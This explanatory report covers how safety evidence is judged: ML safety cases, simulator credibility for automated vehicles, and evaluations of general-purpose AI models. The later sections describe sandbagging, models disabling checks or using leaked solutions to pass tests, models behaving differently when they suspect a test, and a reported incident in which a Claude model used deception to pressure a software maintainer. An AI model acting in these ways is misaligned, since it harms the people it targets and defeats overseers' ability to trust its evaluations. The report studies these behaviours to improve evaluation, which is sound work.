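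### What else goes into the case

Tests can support only a claim of a moderate failure rate, so the developer has to combine them with other evidence, such as mathematical proof. In the stop-sign example, a tool called DeepCert verifies that simulated fog below a certain level will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. The developer can then compare that level with the fog the car is likely to meet. The result applies only to those images and that model of fog, and Paterson and colleagues note that such methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks used in industry.

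The development process provides further evidence. In *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020) model how information passes through the development of a machine-learning component, to find where hazardous errors could enter and which controls might catch them. A reviewer could use such a model to decide which records to request, such as those from the step where engineers shrink images before training.

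A good process does not guarantee a good product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. In their analysis, adding a long test without failures to evidence of a good process increases confidence, but not dramatically.

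For conventional software, they suggest that good practice supports a different claim, that the program may contain no relevant faults. A simple program might achieve this, but it is unrealistic for a complex learned component, since *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* accepts that some errors are inevitable. The developer therefore has to argue that the rest of the car can cope with the detector's mistakes.

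That argument can rely on radar, a map of known stop signs, or a check that rejects objects that seem to jump across the road between frames. The developer needs evidence showing which mistakes each safeguard catches and whether it fails in the same conditions as the camera. Fog affects radar less than it affects the camera, but radar can't read a sign. The map would help in fog, except when the sign is a temporary one put up that morning. The reviewer would learn more from tests of the detector and map together, on temporary signs in fog, than from another thousand clear images.

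People have used AMLAS to build safety arguments for real components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses it in a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. According to Paterson and colleagues, this work emphasised the importance of the requirements and the operating context, especially when combined with further evaluation in simulation. Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. For the sepsis tool, doctors, engineers and developers worked closely to define what counted as an unsafe recommendation.

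These applications show that teams can produce the artifacts, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to set precise safety metrics, justify the data criteria on safety grounds, or check that test evidence remains valid throughout a system's life. A developer that follows all six stages must therefore still defend its choice of 0.90, and the reviewer may reasonably ask for 0.95.

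## When is a simulation result acceptable as evidence?

Developers run many of their tests in simulation, where a program imitates the road, the weather, the sensors and the movement of the car. They do this because some tests are hard to run on real roads and others, such as having a child run into the road, are too dangerous. To test a stop-sign detector and a map together on temporary signs in fog, for example, a developer has to wait for fog and then find the signs.

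Unlike a track test, a simulated test can mislead because the simulator gets the physics wrong. The log may correctly record what the car's software did, but the simulator may have given wet roads the same grip as dry ones. The log therefore needs supporting evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for the decision. Engineers call a documented judgement on this question a credibility assessment.

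### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether the simulation program correctly implements its designers' model. Validation checks whether its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. Uncertainty analysis estimates how large the remaining error could be. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires evidence on all three.

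An engineer can do much of the verification on a computer. Suppose a simulator updates the car's position every tenth of a second. At 40 miles an hour, the car travels about 1.8 metres between updates, so the simulator may put the stopping point in the wrong place. The engineer reruns the test with updates every hundredth of a second, and if the stopping point changes, the original updates were too far apart. The regulation calls this calculation verification. It also requires code verification, which looks for bugs, and sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs slightly to find which ones affect the result most.

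A program can pass all these checks and still use a friction value for the wrong tyres. Validation costs more because finding that error requires measurements from real cars.

The manufacturer has to consider uncertainty from errors in the input data, the values it estimated for the model, and the model's structure. It should also separate natural variation from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge. For example, the same car will stop in slightly different places on the same track however much the engineers know, but they can reduce their uncertainty about tyre wear by measuring the tyres. The manufacturer then works out how these uncertainties affect the simulated result and adds a corresponding safety margin.

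### Stopping distances, simulated and measured

Suppose the developer wants to use simulation to show that the car stops before the line once the detector has found a sign. The simulator calculates the stopping distance *d* from the speed *v*, a delay *τ* before the brakes act, and a constant deceleration *a*:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The team sets the delay at 0.5 seconds and the deceleration at 7 metres per second squared. It also writes down a tolerance before anyone drives on the track. At each speed, the simulated distance must be within 5% of the mean measured distance. Drivers then make five stops at each of three speeds on a dry track. The measurements in this example are invented.

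| Speed | Simulated distance | Mean measured distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 10.2 m | 10.4 m | 1.9% |
| 30 mph | 19.6 m | 20.1 m | 2.5% |
| 40 mph | 31.8 m | 33.0 m | 3.6% |

The error is the difference between the simulated and measured stopping distances, divided by the measured distance. In its guide to the regulation, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends this formula for comparing single values. All three errors are within the tolerance. But the simulated distance was too short every time, which makes the car look safer than it is, and the gap grows with speed.

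Five stops is also a small sample. At 40 mph the cars took 32.1, 33.4, 32.6, 33.9 and 33.0 metres to stop, a standard deviation of 0.70 metres. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean is 33.0 ± 2.78 × 0.70/√5, or about 32.1 to 33.9 metres, so the simulator's true error could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The developer can't yet be confident that the error is within the tolerance it set. Twenty stops with the same mean and spread would lower the upper end of the error range to about 4.6%.

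The JRC also suggests a t-test, which assumes the simulator is accurate unless the measurements differ too much from its result. Here *t* = (33.0 − 31.8) × √5/0.70, or about 3.8. That exceeds the critical value of 2.78, so the test rejects the simulator even though its measured error is within the tolerance. If careless measurement had given a standard deviation of 2 metres, *t* would have been about 1.3 and the same simulator would have passed. A developer shouldn't be able to pass by measuring badly. Comparing the whole confidence interval with the tolerance avoids this, because careless measurement widens the interval and makes it harder to pass.

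The developer also can't use the average to predict where the next car will stop. With this much scatter, a single stop from 40 mph could plausibly take 35.1 metres, 3.3 metres more than the simulator predicts. A real car may therefore cross the line even if the simulated car stops two metres before it.

The team could lower the deceleration to 6.64, which would bring the simulator within 1% of the measured mean at all three speeds. But they would then have used these fifteen stops to calibrate (adjust) the simulator, and could no longer use them to validate it. The JRC advises using different scenarios for calibration and validation, for much the same reason that AMLAS keeps verification data away from the people who train a model.

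Suppose a colleague wants to cite the original comparison for a road with a 60 mph limit. The simulator predicts 64.8 metres. If its error grows with the square of the speed, the real distance will be about 2.7 metres longer, an error of 4%. If the error grows with the cube, the difference will be about 4 metres, or 6%. Given the scatter, both patterns fit the track results, but only the first would meet the tolerance. There may also be new effects at 60 mph that slower runs would not have revealed, such as the brakes getting hot enough to lose force. The developer tested at 20 to 40 mph on a dry track, so it can reasonably apply the results to 35 mph in dry conditions with the same tyres, but not to 60 mph or to 35 mph in the rain.

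### What the vehicle rules require

The European regulation sets out five properties for judging a simulator: capability (what it can do and the associated risks), accuracy (how well it reproduces the target data), correctness (how sound its data and algorithms are), usability (what training its users need) and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to document five kinds of information about these properties.

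| Subject | What the manufacturer documents |
|---|---|
| Management | Every release used for certification, what changed in it, the software and hardware it ran on, and who accepted it |
| Staff | Why the manufacturer trusts the people who validated the simulator and the people who ran the tests on it |
| Data | Where the validation data came from, their quality, how the team calibrated the models, and which set-up produced each output |
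| Analysis and description | The purpose of the tests, the assumptions, the known limitations, the sources of uncertainty, and why the tolerance is acceptable |
| Verification, validation and uncertainty | The checks on code and calculations, the comparisons with real measurements, and the estimated uncertainty of the results |

The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook" and delivers it with the matching release of the simulator and its data. The approval authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests, but it may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's expertise with its own. This restriction is odd, since an outsider might well want to question whether the team knew when to distrust its results.

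The regulation sets no numerical threshold like the 5% in the stopping-distance example. According to the JRC, simulators differ too much for anyone to set meaningful thresholds for all of them. The manufacturer therefore chooses a threshold during the analysis, justifies it for the purpose of the test, and shows that the simulator meets it. A reviewer can check the arithmetic quickly but will learn more from the justification. For a car that has to stop before a line, 5% of the stopping distance at 40 mph is about a metre and a half, and the manufacturer has to explain why an error of that size is harmless.

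The assessment sets an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulator. The regulation is less clear about how wide that envelope can be. It calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them. The JRC is more cautious. It says validation can't guarantee accuracy over an unlimited range, so the manufacturer should state the bounds and how far the intended use goes beyond them. Because it expects some extrapolation, it advises testing each part of the simulator separately as well as the whole, and gives more credit to models based on physical laws than to ones that only fit past data. Physics gives a reason to expect the braking formula to work at 60 mph, but the formula leaves out heat, and the developer would find that out only by braking from that speed.

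The regulation has been in force since 2022 and initially limited registrations to 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting that limit for self-parking cars and does not change the rules on simulators.

The United Nations has written a similar regulation, which many more countries could apply. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires manufacturers to show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are all credible, and to submit a safety case. The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they were not yet binding in early December. A United Nations notice dated 30 July 2026 gives countries six months to object to Regulation No.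 185, which takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

A companion text, called a global technical regulation, enters national law more slowly. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, each country that has signed the relevant agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a text into its own law, and can give notice if it finds that it can't. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulator they use.

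Much of the detail is still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence the UN rules call for. Its drafters expected to restructure the guidance for a September meeting. In May, workshop participants discussed extending simulated tests to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement.

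### How much credibility a decision needs

A simulation that only helps engineers choose which tests to do first doesn't need fifteen track runs to justify it. The best-known method for matching validation effort to the decision a simulation supports is V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices.

The company starts by writing down the question it wants to answer and the model's "context of use", the exact job the model will do in answering it. It then works out the model risk by grading how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence ("model influence") and how much harm a wrong decision could do ("decision consequence"). The higher the risk, the more rigour the company has to plan for each of thirteen credibility factors, which range from software quality to how relevant the validation tests are to the context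 of use.

Suppose a company makes a stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, in twelve sizes. It could use a model to find the size most likely to crack, then test that size in the laboratory. A poor model may lead it to test the wrong size, but it will still have laboratory results. If it relies on the model alone to argue that none of the twelve will crack in ten years, the model has much more influence on the conclusion. The harm from a cracked stent is the same in both cases, so the second use needs a better-validated model.

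The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this method in its 2023 guidance on simulations in applications for medical devices. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It sorts the supporting evidence into eight categories, including code verification, laboratory comparisons, and comparisons with data from living patients or animals. It puts calibration results in a separate category so that nobody can count a model's good fit to its calibration data as validation.

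In January 2025, the FDA proposed a separate framework for AI models in draft guidance on drugs and biological products. It applies when a company uses an AI model's output to support a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft has seven steps: define the question, define the context of use, assess the model risk, plan how to establish credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and any departures from the plan, and decide whether the model is adequate.

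In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants an AI model to pick out patients who can safely go home after taking the drug. The model alone would make that decision, and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. If such a model isn't credible enough, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously, add safeguards, or change it. In this example, the company might also have a doctor examine each patient.

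NASA also grades influence and consequence, and defines influence by what other data exist. According to the JRC's summary of the 2016 edition of the standard, NASA-STD-7009A, a simulation has "controlling" influence when there are no test data for the real system, none for a similar system, and no other analysis. Its influence is negligible when there are ample data from the real system in its real environment. The consequence grades range from inconsequential to permanent disability or death. Projects whose combined grade is high must do the full credibility assessment, and the technical authority decides whether those in the middle must do it too.

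The standard also describes levels from 0 to 4 for each aspect of credibility. For validation, level 4 requires every output to agree with the real system across its full operating range. These levels are easier to defend than the scores from 0 to 100 that McCardel and colleagues criticised, because each describes something a reviewer can look for.

NASA wrote the standard after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing during launch. The piece was hundreds of times larger than the fragments in the program's test data. The engineers' slides mentioned this, but managers took the analysis as reassurance.

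*Columbia* also shows a problem that none of these methods removes. A simulation has the most influence when there are no real data, but nobody can validate it properly without them. The developer simulating a child running into the road can validate the simulation's parts separately, by measuring the brakes on a track and testing the detector on a child-sized dummy, but it still has to assume that real children move like the simulated ones. If it can't support that assumption, it should rely less on the simulation, for instance by lowering the car's speed near schools.

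### A golf cart that mistook a car for a bed

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers tested a self-driving golf cart in two artificial environments. One was entirely virtual. In the other, the real cart ran on rollers in a small room, facing a panel with a picture of a car or a person.

Simulating the full view of the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, was too slow, so the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a very powerful computer, the simulator ran only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, and the delay built up. Timing also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. If a result changed after engineers modified the software, they could not assume that the modification was the cause. The European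 regulation addresses this problem by requiring that manufacturers be able to reproduce the results of simulations that contain random elements.

In the test room, the cart's vision software often classified the panel as a bed, probably because the picture of the car had so much white space around it. It also identified some nearby equipment as a fridge. Those mistakes came from the test set-up, but the room tests also revealed real faults that the virtual tests had missed. A single mistaken braking signal brought the cart to a complete halt, and the LiDAR sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, which it was supposed to cover. The virtual tests had concentrated on the control software, while these faults came from how the real equipment behaved.

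Testing in a small room also introduced distortions, because the team scaled down the distances and speeds, and the vision sensors then gave erratic readings at close range. Bloomfield and colleagues still thought a good simulator might be the better choice in some cases, since realistic physical tests are complex and expensive. They compared several kinds of test and found a trade-off. Engineers can control and repeat virtual tests and trace faults to their source, but the inputs may be unrealistic. Road tests have real inputs, including surprises, but they are hard to repeat and their faults are hard to trace. A developer who relies on one kind of test should therefore expect to miss some faults. These findings come from one early prototype, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

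### What a reviewer can ask for

Reviewers of British vehicle trials have a guide written for them. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), from the body that coordinates the country's test sites for self-driving vehicles, tells them to look for checks on three parts of a simulator:

- the sensors, including flaws such as lens distortion and radar noise
- the vehicle, including how it responds to steering and braking
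- the surroundings, including the weather

The sensor model deserves particular attention because the simplest kind gives the driving software a list of the objects in the scene, so the car never misses a stop sign unless something hides it. A million runs with such a model could show that the car brakes correctly for every sign it knows about, but would provide no evidence of how well its detector works. The JRC wants manufacturers to use more realistic models wherever perception is critical.

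Zenzic recommends running the same tests, or ones as similar as possible, in simulation and in reality, over a range of conditions. It warns that a good match in dry weather does not guarantee one in rain. The team can also test one part at a time. For example, it can send the same steering command to the real and simulated cars and compare their paths, so that a fault in the sensor model can't affect the comparison.

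Under the guide, simulated scenarios should also cover the conditions of the trial, including the extremes and any local peculiarities. One of its examples is a street lined with bins on refuse collection day. A simulator without bins could miss a problem they cause, even if it models everything else accurately.

Zenzic's guide lets the reviewer judge how closely simulation and reality must agree, because the industry had not settled on methods or measures. It accepts looser agreement where a safety driver can take over on a test track, or where most of the evidence comes from physical tests. It requires a safety case to include both the simulated results and an argument about what they show. The guide is meant for trials and describes full commercial use as a very different challenge.

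### Simulated environments for software agents

These rules were written for vehicles, medical products and spacecraft. Developers of AI agents also use simulated environments, such as a copy of a company's computer system where the agent can act without doing harm. The bank's red team worked in one with 5,000 fictional accounts.

Much of the paperwork applies directly. The bank can keep each release of its copy, record which release produced each transcript, list the known differences from the live system, and set a tolerance before comparing the two. Grading influence and consequence also makes sense. If simulated conversations are the bank's only evidence that the assistant keeps account data private, they have controlling influence. The bank could reduce that influence by launching first to a few hundred customers, with staff reading every conversation.

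The bank's copy of its system can run the same access-control code as the live system, whereas the car maker's simulator can only approximate a wet road. The copy's data and simulated customers are less realistic than its code. Fictional accounts may be tidier than real ones, with no closed joint accounts or misspelt names. If another language model plays the customers, its messages may be more patient and polite than those of real customers.

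The European regulation distinguishes closed-loop tests, in which the simulated surroundings respond to the system, from open-loop tests, which play back a recording. Replaying old customer messages to a new assistant is an open-loop test. The messages are genuine, but the customer can't react to the new answers, so the bank learns little about how the assistant would handle a thief who changes tactics after each refusal.

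Exact repetition is harder because a language model may give different answers to the same message, so the bank should run each test many times and report the spread. To validate the copy, the bank could send the same few hundred ordinary requests to the copy and the live system, and compare how often the assistant looks up an account, refuses or makes an error.

The main difficulty is defining the validated range. The track runs covered 20 to 40 mph, so 60 is clearly outside it. Nobody has a comparable scale for conversations, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether a new kind of request lies between the ones the bank compared or far beyond them. There is also no equivalent of the laws of motion to justify extrapolating. And unlike brakes, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently, in which case a close match on ordinary requests would not show how it behaves when it has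 a chance to do harm.

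## When do evaluations of a general-purpose model support a safety claim?

A stop-sign detector has one task, but the language model behind the bank's chat assistant can also write software and explain chemistry, and its developer has no full specification of what else it can do. Without one, nobody can say what a complete set of tests would cover. Nobody knows how often users will make each kind of request either, so there is no agreed operational profile, and a failure rate calculated from clean tests may not hold in use.

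The result also depends on the tester. A sign detector needs no prompting, but a language model that fails a task may succeed once the tester rewords the instructions, gives it tools or lets it reason for longer. Trying to get the best performance a model is capable of is called elicitation, and a reviewer can't conclude much from a score without knowing how much elicitation the tester did.

### Ability, behaviour and resistance to attack

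Three kinds of artifact record tests of general-purpose models, and developers sometimes cite one where the claim needs another.

| Artifact | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model can't do a dangerous task, even when skilled people help it | Whether a model that can do the task would choose to |
| Behaviour evaluation | In situations like the tested ones, the model rarely does harm | What it does elsewhere, and what an attacker could make it do |
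| Red-team report | Attackers with a stated skill, access and time did not get past the safeguards | What better or more patient attackers would achieve |

Suppose testers ask a model a hundred times to write an attack program and it refuses every time. The refusals show how the model responds to such requests, but not whether it could write the program. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that readers of a model report, the document a developer publishes with a new model, often can't tell whether a low score reflects limited ability, weak elicitation or safeguards that testers didn't try hard to bypass.

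### Whether the task measures the ability

Suppose a developer wants to release a small model and claims that it can't break into a well-defended company network without an expert's help. The developer can't test this on other people's networks, so it gives the model forty exercises in finding flaws in small practice programs. These exercises are proxy tasks, which stand in for an ability that nobody can test directly.

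If the model fails all forty exercises, that supports the claim that it can't break in only if a real attack requires the same skill and the exercises are no harder than a real attack. Failing at an easy, necessary step is good evidence that the model can't carry out the whole attack. But if an attacker could get in with a stolen password instead, the exercises tested a step the attacker can skip. A claim that the model *can* break in needs tasks at least as hard as the real ones, so exercises that suit one claim may be useless for the other.

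A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered published academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show how good developers' private tests for dangerous abilities are, and outsiders have less chance to find faults in those tests.

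*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives a procedure for avoiding such problems. The network links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, state what the definition leaves out, measure any component skills separately, and read some of the test items. It also warns that choosing to grade answers automatically favours whatever a machine can score easily. The developer in the example may have chosen small practice programs because a script can check the answers but would have trouble judging a plan for a long intrusion.

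Changing a test's format can make it a better proxy. OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can help, but want developers to document them.

A score of 10% could be alarming or trivial, so the reviewer also needs a human baseline. She has to know who the people were, how the developer recruited them, whether they had the same time and tools as the model, and whether they had an incentive to do well. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some developers report that a model beat the human average without saying how expert the humans were. If the safety claim is about expert-level help, learning that the model beat forty students at finding software flaws would be of little use to her.

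A human uplift study more directly tests a claim about what a model adds to a person's abilities. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well the two groups do a task. Christopher Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, judge such studies by four established kinds of validity and add a principle about transparency and repeatability. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies. A recurring difficulty was that the models, the users' skill and the ordinary tools keep changing, so a result can be out of date soon after the study ends.

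### How hard the testers tried

The record of a capability evaluation should show how the testers arrived at the final setup. The International Network wants them to document every change to the prompts and settings, why they made it and what effect it had, as well as the configurations they discarded. Relevant settings include how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on.

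The network's guide also recommends splitting the test items. Testers explore with two to five items, use 70–80% of the set to improve their prompts, and report results only on the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at. The guide calls tuning prompts on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, though it doesn't weaken a claim that the model lacks a capability, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. The split also leaves fewer items for the final result. If testers hold back 25 of 100 items and the model fails all 25, it could still succeed on about 11% of similar items.

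The amount of testing needed depends on whom the developer is worried about. If the claim is about criminals who can spend £10,000 on computing and a month on prompts, an afternoon's testing by one engineer is weak evidence for it. A developer can also test its testers, as the bank did with the old release. For example, the developer could train a model to hide an ability and see whether the testers can bring it out.

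### Why failing a test proves less than passing it

One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but to show that it can't, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool and number of attempts that a user might try, which is impossible. If the model has a 1% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt, testers who give it ten attempts will see only failures about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A user who gives it 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

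The model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The resulting failure looks much like one caused by a lack of ability.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much elicitation matters. Before the test, the reviewer thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability. The table gives her view afterwards, depending on how often a model with the ability would pass and how often one without it would.

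| Test | Model with the ability passes | Model without it passes | Probability of ability after a pass | Probability of inability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest elicitation | 60% | 2% | 97% | 71% |
| Strong elicitation | 95% | 2% | 98% | 95% |
| Modest elicitation, leaked answers | 60% | 30% | 67% | 64% |

With modest elicitation, a model that passes almost certainly has the ability being tested, but a model that fails still has a 29% chance of having it. Better elicitation makes a failure much stronger evidence of inability, though it barely changes the strength of a pass as evidence of ability. A developer who argues that its model lacks an ability should therefore put most of its effort into trying to elicit that ability.

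As the bottom row shows, a pass is strong evidence only if the success was genuine. The International Network lists ways models score without solving the task, such as searching for the answers online, disabling the checks that would have failed them, or finding a solution left in the test environment. A reviewer who reads the transcript of a surprising success can often tell whether it was genuine. A transcript of a failure is less useful, because it can't show what a better prompt would have produced.

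### Graders, leaks and pass marks

A second language model often grades the answers. The International Network recommends checking its grades against human judgements on a representative sample, but this may not be enough when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose the bank's assistant leaks data in 20 of 2,000 conversations, and the grader catches 16 of the leaks but wrongly flags 40 of the other 1,980 conversations. It agrees with human graders 97.8% of the time but misses a fifth of the leaks. A grader that passed every conversation would agree 99% of the time and miss every leak. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain about two leaks, too few to show how often the grader misses them. The bank should therefore also have people grade a sample with many known leaks, and report the missed leaks and false alarms separately.

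Test items can leak into a model's training data, and a model trained on them, or only on their format, may score higher than it would on new ones. In a capability evaluation this errs towards caution, because the model seems more dangerous than it is, but in a behaviour evaluation a model that has learned the approved answers seems safer than it is. Keeping the questions private helps prevent this. NIST, the American standards institute, began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen. It is starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST still lists how to measure the overlap between training data and test data as an open question.

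The developer must also justify its pass mark. Suppose it treats solving 8 of the 40 exercises as a sign of danger, and the model solves 4. A 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate on similar exercises runs from about 4% to 23%, so the true rate could still be 20%, the danger level. The reviewer would want a bigger test and an explanation of how the developer chose 8. The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues supports such limits with a report on a consultation, including the experts' names, the method and the results. The case also leaves a margin for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training. Once improvements made by others have used up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

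### The model that was tested and the one on sale

Which configuration to test depends on the claim. For an inability claim, testers should switch off the safeguards, since someone may find a way round them after release. McCaslin and colleagues cite reports that gave results only for models with safeguards in place. Such results may understate how dangerous the models would be once someone publishes a jailbreak. For a claim about behaviour, the bank needs results for the assistant as customers will use it, with its filters and standing instructions.

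Evaluation results can also depend on which company runs the model. Some companies may store its numbers less precisely or limit how much text the model can read at once, which may make it fail tasks it could otherwise do. The International Network suggests comparing early results with published scores and investigating large differences.

### Training towards a behaviour test

A developer can raise a model's score on a behaviour test by training it on cases that resemble the test items, even if the items themselves have not leaked. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. This improved the models' scores on that test but not their results on separate audits.

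In the same experiments, the researchers also trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though the training looked little like the test. A good score is therefore stronger evidence if the developer can show that the training did not resemble the test. The reviewer should ask for the scores, a description of the training data, and results on an audit whose contents the training team never saw. Picardi and colleagues withhold verification data from developers for the same reason.

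An average score can also hide whether a system always fails on the same few tasks or on different ones each time, as researchers at Princeton University point out in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The bank's engineers can repair or block a data leak that happens whenever a customer mentions a joint account, but they have no specific case to block if the assistant leaks data in one conversation in a hundred with no pattern. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to distinguish consistent failures from unpredictable ones. Across 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, they found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only slightly, so the bank shouldn't assume that a more capable model will behave more consistently.

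### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better when something in a prompt suggests that it is being evaluated. Some models write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The International Network asks evaluators to report such statements, and warns that their absence does not prove that the model was unaware of the test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

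Conversely, a model might do something harmful in a test only because it thinks nothing is at stake, and a developer might dismiss the result for that reason. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. In October, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that it had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall.

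This makes the excuse much less convincing, though the model may not have believed what the institute told it. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a safety case should not rely on what a model says it would do.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have better dispositions or be better at noticing tests, and the lower attack rate alone is not enough to tell which. An evaluator could compare runs in which the model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not, but a model may suspect a test without saying so. More realistic tests and evidence from actual use would help.

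The original test also ran with internet access and the safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. It is therefore better evidence of the model's dispositions than of what an ordinary customer would have encountered.

### What a red team's hours are worth

When a red team finds nothing, the reviewer needs to know how much the team searched. Hours of skilled work measure this better than the number of attempts, since a program can send thousands of slight variations on one ineffective attack.

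Suppose a team works for 300 hours and finds no way past the safeguards. If discoveries come at a constant average rate, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of one discovery per 100 hours. If 10,000 people each try for an hour after the launch, they could still make as many as 100 discoveries, and many others could use any one of them if the person who found it posted it online. The bound also assumes that outsiders are no better at getting past the safeguards than the team was.

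A claim about how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards is often easier to defend than a claim that nobody can break them. The bank could argue that a skilled attacker would need about a week to break its safeguards, and that its monitoring would detect the attack within a day. To support this argument, it would need a separate test of the monitoring and a red-team report that records how long each successful attack took, what the testers knew about the safeguards, and whether they could see the filters' decisions or had to guess.

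The report should also state what access the testers had. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, discloses which configurations of a model it could test for each evaluation. If it considers the access too limited to judge some aspect of the model, it says so in its public report. It also refuses any funding that depends on the results.

### What developers have to report

Much of what a reviewer needs appears in some set of reporting rules, though none covers all three artifacts in detail.

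| Document | Latest version | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | All evaluations relevant to the most severe risks |
| STREAM | Version 1, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First public draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | First public draft, November 2026 | Studies of how much AI helps people |

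The European Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding rules. They may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect for new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

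Under that chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report, which must include:

- a description of the model, its expected uses and the differences between the versions on offer
- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all relevant evaluation results, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons with human baselines where these apply
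- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a description of the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had
- any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification if there were none

The random samples are valuable because the developer can't pick flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. But if a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, there is a 95% chance that none of the five samples will show it. The chapter also requires elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage and reduces the risk of sandbagging. However, the full report goes to the AI Office and the public receives at most a summary, so an independent reviewer may see little of this evidence. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer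 might turn the chapter into a working policy, including what its model reports would contain.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for public reports, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 questions fall into six groups, covering the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and the interpretation of results. Among other things, the developer should say in advance which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out. It should also report what would prove its conclusions wrong, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

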